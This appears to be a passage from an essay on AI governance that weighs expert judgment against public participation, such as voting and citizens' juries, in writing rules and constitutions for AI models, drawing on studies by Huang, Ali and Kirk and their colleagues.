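Experts have a strong claim to decide questions of fact. A vote can't establish a safe dose of a drug, and training on Chatbot Arena votes showed that people who vote on chatbots don't necessarily reward safe behaviour. Developers also know which rules a model can follow in practice. Huang and colleagues used that knowledge to remove proposals they couldn't implement through training.

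Expertise in medicine or machine learning doesn't settle how blunt a model should be with someone who is frightened, or how to weigh free speech against offence. Huang and colleagues argue that people who suffer a harm are often well placed to recognise it, and cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that alignment needs principles people widely regard as fair. People may accept a rule they voted against if they think the process was fair, but they are less likely to think so when a company's staff choose the rules privately.

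Ali and colleagues conclude that technical expertise should serve democratic participation instead of replacing it. Their finding that retaining disagreement reduced toxicity gives this some support. However, they checked their AI judge against experts' assessments, so the experiment shows that including more people's ratings helped meet a standard that experts had helped set. It leaves open what to do when the public rejects that standard.

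Calling a process public also doesn't settle who should take part. A thousand US adults have no obvious authority over a model that people use in India or Brazil, and separate rules for each country could leave local minorities with little protection. Kirk and colleagues add that people who supply feedback participate only in a limited sense when they have no share in the resulting profits. The organisers have considerable influence too, because they write the opening examples, moderate the proposals and set the cut-off.

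Voting on principles one at a time also avoids the hardest decisions, which are about what to do when principles conflict. The opening examples in Huang and colleagues' experiment included statements that the AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive and that it should not say racist or sexist things. The same person could reasonably agree with both. When two principles in the final constitution conflicted, the researchers left the model to choose between them. A citizens' jury, whose members hear evidence and discuss a question before deciding, could consider such conflicts with advice from experts, though it would involve far fewer people than an online vote.
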